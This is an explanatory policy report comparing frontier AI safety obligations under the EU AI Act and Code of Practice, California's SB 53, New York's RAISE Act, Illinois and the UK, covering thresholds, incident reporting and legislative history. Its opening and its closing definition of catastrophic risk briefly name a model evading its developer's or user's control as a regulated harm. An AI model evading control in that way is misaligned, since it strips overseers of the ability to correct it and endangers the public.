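# How far frontier AI obligations align across the EU Code of Practice, California, New York and the UK

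## What are the four regimes, and which of them bind?

Frontier AI rules are the legal duties and public commitments of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They concern severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic is subject to several sets of these rules at once. The European Union has the AI Act and a Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply with it. California has Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and the United Kingdom relies on promises and voluntary testing.

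In early December 2026, only the AI Act and SB 53 are binding. The RAISE Act becomes binding on 1 January 2027. The Code and the British commitments have no legal force of their own, but a company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet every AI Act duty that the Code helps signatories meet.

### Basic terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Lawmakers use the total number of FLOPs used to train a model as a crude measure of how powerful it is likely to be. Developers can estimate this total before training starts, whereas the model's eventual abilities are much harder to predict.

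Both state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. The AI Act does not use the term "frontier model". Its nearest category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, which has a lower compute figure.

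A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it looks for dangerous capabilities in its models, at what point it treats a capability as a serious risk, and what it does then. Several companies published frameworks before any law required them. The California legislature noted this in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, and added that not every developer was giving the public consistent information. New York's amended bill, on the New York State Senate's site, contains nearly the same sentence.

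An incident report is a notice from a developer to a public authority that something has gone seriously wrong with a model. In California and New York, it gives the date, a short, plain account of the event, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Everyday failures, such as an inaccurate answer or a customer's complaint, do not automatically trigger a report, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out for New York.

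### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for nearly all of them, which the Act calls "providers". Article 55 adds duties for the few whose models carry systemic risk. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour.

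Article 55 does not specify how much evaluation is enough, or how a provider should decide whether it can accept a remaining risk. The Code provides detailed guidance on both. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drew up the Code. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and is the only chapter that bears on catastrophic harm.

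Article 55 of the Act imposes the same duty on a company whether or not it signs the Code, but signing affects how the company can show that it complies. The European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doubts that a company has assessed its model's risks properly, a signatory can point to the Code's measures and its own record of following them. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets Article 55, and the Commission must judge whether that alternative is adequate.

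According to the Commission, companies that sign the Code and adhere to it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, so a company that signs and then ignores it gains little. Signing does not give a company immunity, but departing from the Code is not an offence in itself, since fines under the Act are for infringements of the Act. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice only until the EU has a harmonised technical standard for the same duties. Complying with that standard will carry a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not give.

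The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers may sign at any time, and the list of signatories has changed. Euronews (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. An earlier copy of the Commission's list shows 28 names, and by September 2026 there were 21. The eight that had gone, including Accexible and Lawise, are not developers of frontier models, so the drop is less important than it looks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the large model developers and cloud companies still on the list that readers are most likely to know. The other fifteen signatories are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

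xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else. It must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. On severe risk, however, it stands exactly where OpenAI and Google stand, and calling it a partial signatory can mislead on that point.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all, objecting that signing would hold back innovation and accusing Europe of taking "the wrong path" on AI, as Euronews reported. The AI Act still applies to Meta. The company may design its own way of complying, which gives it more freedom than a signatory has, but the AI Office may find its approach inadequate. Whether Meta's burden is lighter or heavier than a signatory's in practice depends on how strictly the AI Office treats alternatives. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list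 of signatories, and the same reasoning applies to any of their models that falls under Article 55.

### California and New York

Nobody signs up to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They are ordinary statutes, and a developer that meets their definitions has to comply.

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

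The law's main requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the measures itself, but the state's Attorney General may sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

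If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every major model before release, and the company later releases one without those tests, it has broken California law. The law doesn't itself require outside testing before release, but it makes the company's own promise a legal duty.

California's design is close to the reverse of the European one. Article 55 imposes a general duty to assess and reduce risk, and the Code sets out in detail how to meet it. California's legislature chose the subjects a developer's framework must cover and left the developer to decide what to promise on each. The weakness is that a company can promise little and so have few commitments it could break. It may also change its promises, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. However, a company must address every required subject, rivals and critics can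 read what it publishes, and the statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These features make an evasive framework embarrassing and perhaps risky, but not clearly unlawful.

SB 53 imposes some duties directly, whatever a developer's framework contains. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

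New York took longer to reach nearly the same law as California. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes. Those changes came in a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that enacts such agreements. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats it as the final version of the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the result as aligned with California's statute. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier article, so summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 describe rules that no longer exist. The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January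 2027.

New York's framework duty uses the same verbs as California's, and the Attorney General may likewise sue a developer for breaking its framework. But a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). This small difference could matter because New York's phrasing leaves less room for a statement of general intentions, though no court has yet decided how much less.

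The two statutes differ more plainly in how new duties can be added. California mostly needs a new statute, while New York may be able to add some duties by regulation. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is responsible for implementing the state's Act. DIGIT may adopt regulations for that purpose and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Cal OES has no such general power under SB 53. It can designate federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reporting, and another agency, the Department of Technology, can recommend new definitions to the legislature.

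DIGIT's registration portal is already open, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act on 17 November 2026. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

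A developer has to treat the state laws as binding unless Congress or a court displaces them. The federal government's main attempts to discourage these laws so far have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) put it on 29 November. The FRONTIER Act, which would limit what states may demand of AI developers, is still a bill in the House of Representatives. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

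Change may come sooner from California. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend amendments, including mandatory external evaluators and a broader list of reportable incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). These are proposals, and SB 53 still applies as the legislature passed it in 2025.

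### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute that places safety duties specifically on frontier developers. It relies on commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs on models by agreement with their developers.

| Instrument | Legal force | Key dates | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Binding | Applies from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
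| The Code, Safety and Security chapter (EU) | Voluntary; an accepted way to show compliance with Article 55 | Published 10 July 2025 | AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Binding | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Cal OES receives reports; the Attorney General sues |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding from 2027 | Signed December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | DIGIT implements; the Attorney General sues |
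| Commitments and testing (UK) | None | Commitments made May 2024 | None; UK AISI tests by agreement |

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Law firms and officials often describe these regimes as aligned, a word that can mean quite different things. A developer that confuses those meanings may miss a filing.

Alignment can mean identical wording. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same four clauses, so a company's lawyers can start with one reading of an event for both states. But the two states could come to interpret those clauses differently. DIGIT may issue rules that give the shared words a particular meaning in New York, and the courts of one state need not follow those of the other.

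Alignment can also mean that one set of practices satisfies duties that lawmakers worded differently. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. A company that reports to both offices within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Alignment between the EU and the two states has to be mostly of this practical kind, because the AI Act and the state statutes share little wording. A company generally has to follow the stricter rule, and it still has to file the same number of reports.

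The most demanding meaning of alignment is formal recognition, where an authority accepts compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another. The Code has that relation to the AI Act, but the EU, California and New York have no such relation with one another. Both state statutes provide that their duties apply in addition to duties under other law. Each lets a developer replace the state's incident-reporting rules only with federal rules that the state office has designated, and in New York the developer must still send DIGIT copies of its reports. A developer that has reported an incident to the AI Office in Brussels must therefore report it again to Cal OES, and from January to DIGIT, whenever the event meets the state definition.

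## How did the same wording reach several jurisdictions?

California and New York define a reportable incident in the same words because New York copied California's law. Late in 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing a bill the state legislature had passed with California's statute, and most of the California sentences remained after negotiations. California's law also resembles the EU Code, but mainly in the subjects it covers. There is little direct evidence that California's drafters worked from the Code.

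### SB 1047 and the California Report

The oldest element these rules share is the threshold of 10^26 operations that President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used to pick out the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most state bills still use that figure as their reference point and that EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark.

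Senator Wiener adopted the number in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in computing power. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate's final briefing on the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, created a state board to oversee compliance and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

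Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any rules to be based on empirical evidence. Broadband Breakfast attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections. The argument about size can't have been decisive on its own, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. In SB 53's findings, the legislature conceded that smaller developers may pose a catastrophic risk in future and left the problem to later legislation.

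After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but argued for a principle of "trust but verify" and for more disclosure of how companies manage risk. In November 2026, Cuéllar published *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and eleven others, on how California is implementing its law.

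The Secure AI Project, a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, described the Report as the bill's foundation and matched the two point by point. The Report called for transparency about risks and mitigations, which SB 53 addresses by requiring a published safety framework. It also called for disclosure of pre-release tests, which the bill covers by requiring a transparency report for each model. The whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting by developers, with an optional channel for the public, also come from the Report. The Report favoured independent assessment of developers' claims too, but the legislature did not require it in SB 53.

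### Three texts in four months

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the same month the California Report came out. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to anything California later enacted. Like SB 1047, it used two tests for a covered model, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

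Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, first proposed more requirements than the legislature passed. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), his memo introducing the bill called for developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators removed the third-party review and the employee protections before the vote in June. Bores's office believed that New York labor law already covered most or all of the employee section.

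When the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, SB 53 was halfway through California's legislature. The Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. In July, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text. Earlier drafts would also have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and let that office adjust who counted as a large developer. The Assembly inserted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act by amendment on 5 September and passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 a week later, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

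Supporters of SB 53 presented it as a modest step. The Secure AI Project said that large developers had already promised to manage severe risks, and that the bill only made them show the public how they do it. It set no technical standards and left smaller companies alone. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, argued in a letter that "catastrophic risk" was too vague a term to comply with, that scenarios such as a model evading human control were highly abstract, and that published safety details could help competitors and attackers. Part of the letter concerned an earlier draft. For instance, the association objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the enacted law.

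Other critics thought the law was too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened it and that California had traded away safety and liability provisions. The outside-evaluator duty did not last long, which is consistent with that complaint.

### The New York negotiation

New York's governor can offer to sign a bill that has already passed in return for a chapter amendment, and the threat of a veto gives the governor considerable leverage. Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act, and by then California had its own law.

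Hochul first proposed replacing the whole New York bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused. She treated the proposal as her best offer, but the sponsors could not accept such large concessions, and for a time neither side compromised.

The legislators then won back several points within California's text, starting with faster incident reporting. Hochul's proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if it had definitely occurred. The sponsors restored their 72-hour deadline and extended the duty to cases where a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

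The sponsors also won the stricter wording of the framework duty, "handles" and "in detail". Because they bargained for these words, a court that considers legislative history would have some reason to think the wording requires more than California's. Their other gain was DIGIT and its power to make rules.

The sponsors lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and the test that used computing costs to decide which companies the law covers. Route Fifty notes that many AI developers attract large investments while earning little revenue, so a revenue test can miss companies that a cost test would catch.

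Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, with an approval memo that made her signature conditional on the agreed changes, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both sides therefore expected to replace the text before it took effect. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), a law-firm alert of 5 January, described the June bill's scope, including its $100 million threshold, and warned that changes were coming.

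Bores introduced the chapter amendment in the Assembly the next day as A9449. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the Senate version as S8828. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The two sides described the result differently. In the December press release, preserved by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul said that the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Bores stressed the departures from California and told reporters that they proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. The claim was fair on reporting deadlines and rulemaking, but California's statute protects whistleblowers and New York's does not.

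### The two texts side by side

The copying is evident from the wording, even without reports of the negotiation. The table compares passages from AGORA's copy of SB 53 with New York's amending bill (New York State Legislature, 2026).

| Passage | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | "California is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research" | "New York is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research" |
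| Framework duty | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following" | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following" |
| Incident deadline | "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" | "within seventy-two hours from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" |

California's statute opens with sixteen findings. New York's opens with ten of them, lightly edited and in the same order. Both legislatures name wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI. In two of the six findings that New York left out, California credits its working group and the group's Report, and in a third it praises whistleblower protections, which New York's Act lacks. The framework's ten subjects also match, item by item, and the definitions of catastrophic risk list the same crimes, including "theft by false pretense".

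A cross-reference error in New York's bill is better evidence of copying than any of these matches. California's law exempts certain documents from public-records requests, including the assessments of risk from internal use that section 22757.12 requires developers to submit. New York's bill has the same exemption and cites section 1421, which corresponds to California's 22757.12, but New York's drafters had moved the duty to submit the assessments to section 1422. A court would probably still read the exemption as the legislature intended, but the mistake is hard to explain unless someone adapted California's text and forgot to update the number.

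Some of New York's smaller edits give the state more control. In California, a large developer may set its own reasonable schedule for sending those summaries of internal risk, but in New York any schedule it requests needs DIGIT's agreement.

### What changed from the June 2025 bill

The amended text omits most of the June bill. The left side of this comparison is based on accounts by MultiState and A&O Shearman, and the right side on the amended text.

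| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs; also "distilled" models costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 FLOP, with no separate rule for distilled models |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing in total | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates, in the previous year |
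| Harm threshold | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if the developer finds an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To DIGIT within 72 hours; imminent danger to life, to a suitable authority within 24 hours |
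| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Cost of supervision | No charge on developers | Large developers pay a share |

A distilled model is one trained to imitate a larger model. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators mentioned distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, and later realized that small, powerful models could be made in other ways too.

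Route Fifty's phrase "watered down" fits most of these rows, especially the removal of the ban and the 90% cut in fines. But some changes strengthened the bill. Lowering the harm threshold from 100 people to 50 brings more risks within the law. The amendment also extended the law to the danger of a model evading its developer's control, an addition CSIS traces to SB 53.

### Illinois and other states

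Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law shares its scope, definitions and core obligations with the laws of California and New York, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and adds mandatory independent audits. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois followed California. CSIS reports that SB 315 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours to report imminent threats to life. Its drafters seem to have started from California's SB 53, or at least to have preferred its deadlines.

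A Massachusetts bill that has not passed, S. 2630, is even closer to California's text. According to CSIS, it sets thresholds of 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue and 50 deaths, and has the same two reporting deadlines. As under SB 53, developers would have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators but wouldn't have to hire any. Legislators could have picked other values for any of these, so a coincidence is very unlikely. Matching numbers are still weaker evidence of copying than matching sentences, because a drafter can borrow a threshold and write everything else from scratch.

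The link to Utah is looser. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, mention transparency bills in Utah and Michigan that overlap with SB 53, but overlap is a weaker claim than copying. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, covers the same topics as SB 53 but treats several of them differently. It decides which developers it covers by their computing costs, much as New York's June bill did. It also requires outside audits and lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

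California's approach has reached Congress too. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, whose section on frontier models has the same main elements as the state laws. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

### California and the EU

SB 53 and the Code both call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models and report incidents. If California's drafters had taken this list from the Code, the bill's official record might show some trace of it. The legislature's sixteen findings credit the governor's working group and its Report, and none mentions the EU or the Code. The Senate's thirteen-page final floor analysis covers SB 1047, the veto, the Report and the arguments on both sides, but does not mention Europe.

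In the supporters' letter in that analysis, the Secure AI Project cited the Report, companies' voluntary commitments and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. It also noted that CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 initiates, mirrored one already under way in New York. A group this willing to name precedents had no obvious reason to hide a European one, unless it feared that the comparison would lose the bill votes.

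The statute's closest links to the Code are two general references to international standards. Developers must describe how they incorporate "international standards" into their frameworks, and the Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards when it recommends new definitions. A developer could cite the Code to meet the first requirement, but the statute doesn't name it.

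The Code may still have had some influence. The Commission published it eight weeks before the September amendments, and OpenAI asked California in 2025 to accept compliance with EU rules as compliance with its own, so the Code was at least part of the debate. Legislators also borrow without saying so. Comparing the texts does little to settle the question. The Code and the California law both set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the Code applies it to the least urgent of four categories, while California applies it to all incidents that do not pose an imminent danger to life.

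A common source is easier to show. Several developers' safety frameworks predate all of these laws, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to follow such practices. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that compared companies' published frameworks with the Code and found a great deal of agreement. Drafters in Brussels and Sacramento could have arrived at similar requirements by starting from what the same few companies already did.

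### Coordination, shared experts or industry pressure?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an "intentionally coordinated set", in which each state supplies a different layer. It infers this from the laws' common terms and describes no meetings or agreements. CSIS also states that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, but gives no details.

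New York's history counts against a joint plan between legislatures. The New York sponsors passed a bill quite unlike SB 53, resisted California's text when Hochul proposed it, and then boasted of the places where they had avoided it. It was Hochul who chose to align New York with California. Newsom had invited other states to follow by presenting SB 53 as a blueprint, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports, but that did not amount to an agreement between the states. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The new frontier*, call the outcome a "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels effect" by which EU rules spread abroad, and the label fits New York well. Coordination is more plausible for Illinois, which acted last and could see what the other two laws lacked, but ordinary imitation would have produced the same result.

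CSIS explains the shared wording as "coevolution", meaning that these rules developed side by side because the same people and companies worked on several of them at once. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the California Report. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied in nearly every jurisdiction.

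Coevolution is the best available explanation for the likeness between California and the EU, because it accounts for similar ideas in different words. But it is hard to disprove. Bommasani's two roles show that ideas could have travelled between the projects, but not which ones did or in which direction. Coevolution also cannot explain New York, where the wording came from a proposal Hochul made.

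The third explanation is that companies push every legislature towards the lightest text available. Much of the record fits this explanation. SB 1047 failed after industry objections, California's outside-evaluator duty lasted only a few months, and New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that Hochul never publicly explained why she wanted California's text. They think she probably saw it as less likely to provoke an industry backlash, and they note that many observers saw the change as a concession to tech companies.

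CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after SB 53 became law. A company that already has to comply with California's statute loses little if New York enacts the same one, but a stricter law would add costs. SB 53 therefore became useful to the industry, although eight business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill in September 2025. By December, according to Bores, some in the industry were treating it as the most any state should require.

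Even so, New York did not adopt Hochul's opening proposal, the lightest text on offer. The sponsors obtained a shorter deadline and a regulator that can make rules, and the final Act charges large developers for the cost of supervision. Illinois then enacted the audits that California had dropped. Industry pressure explains fairly well why the release ban and the larger fines disappeared, and why California's text became the starting point elsewhere, but it has not stopped legislators from adding to that text. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that outside audits could return to California under its next governor.

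## Which developers, models and harms are covered?

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than California's and New York's. The AI Act's strictest duties start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, compared with 10^26 in the two state laws. The states also reserve most of their duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while the AI Act does not use revenue to decide which models it covers. The UK has no statute and therefore no legal threshold.

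### The EU threshold

Article 55 applies only to models that meet two conditions. The first is that the model must be general-purpose, meaning it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is still not general-purpose, however much computing power went into training it.

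The model must also carry systemic risk. The legal test, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, is whether it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This threshold is a shortcut for applying the test, and it can include models that lack these capabilities or miss models that have them.

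If the figure overstates what a model can do, its developer may contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computing needs before the main training run, so the notice can be due before the model exists. In the notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

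Safeguards do not help a developer make this argument. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with strong safeguards still carries systemic risk, and the safeguards count towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk. A developer has a better chance if it can show that its model is less advanced than the leading models, which the Commission judges at the time of notification. The Commission expects that standard to rise, so a new model slightly above 10^25 FLOP had a weaker case in 2025 than it would have now.

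If the figure understates a model's abilities, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the computing power used (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

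The EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but the European Commission notes that this exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk. Developers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The state thresholds

The state laws place most duties on the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it, so it can have that status months before it releases the model. Neither state has a procedure for contesting the figure or for applying the law to a smaller model.

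A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business anywhere counts, so a small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could qualify. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 will become large on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, and neither statute gives it a transition period.

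California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt small frontier developers only from the heavier duties. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, writes in the chart *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law applies to small developers, but notes elsewhere in it that the transparency report duty applies to every frontier developer.

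### How later training counts

When a developer keeps training its own model, all the regimes add the extra computing to the total, so a model can cross a threshold after its release. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. The state laws count the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications.

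The rules differ when one company modifies another's model. Suppose company X trains a model with 9x10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and company Y trains it further with 2x10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the Commission would normally treat Y as the provider of a new model only if Y used more than a third of the original compute. Y used 22%, so X alone has Article 55 duties. If Y had used 4x10^25 FLOP, or 44%, it would also be a provider with Article 55 duties. If Y couldn't find out or estimate X's compute, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, which both amounts exceed. The Commission says few modifications are currently this large.

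The state laws leave the same case unclear. Together, X and Y used 1.1x10^26 operations, enough to make the result a frontier model. But AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and neither company has used that much by itself. On this reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. A regulator could respond that X's computing power counts toward Y's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run. New York uses the same words, and DIGIT could perhaps settle the matter there by regulation.

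### Territory and universities

The RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", according to the text on the New York State Senate's site. Deploying a model means making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Offering a chatbot to customers in New York clearly counts, so a company that sells across the United States can hardly avoid the law.

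The Act does not define "operating". In its ordinary sense, the word would include running a model on servers in the state. It probably also covers a company whose staff use an unreleased model for their own work in a Manhattan office, which "deployed" does not cover. DIGIT has the power to define the term, and companies with unreleased models have the most reason to want a definition.

SB 53 has no clause about territory. Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply to developers outside California. Gluck's chart goes further and describes the law as "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders", but bases this on Newsom's description of the law as a blueprint. His hope that other states will copy SB 53 doesn't establish where it applies.

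The AI Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also cover models that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption would not cover a New York university that sold access to a frontier model, or a Massachusetts university whose model ran in New York. The Act separately exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. California has no academic exemption, though few universities could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

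### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

Catastrophic risk, in the definition the two states share, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
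- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

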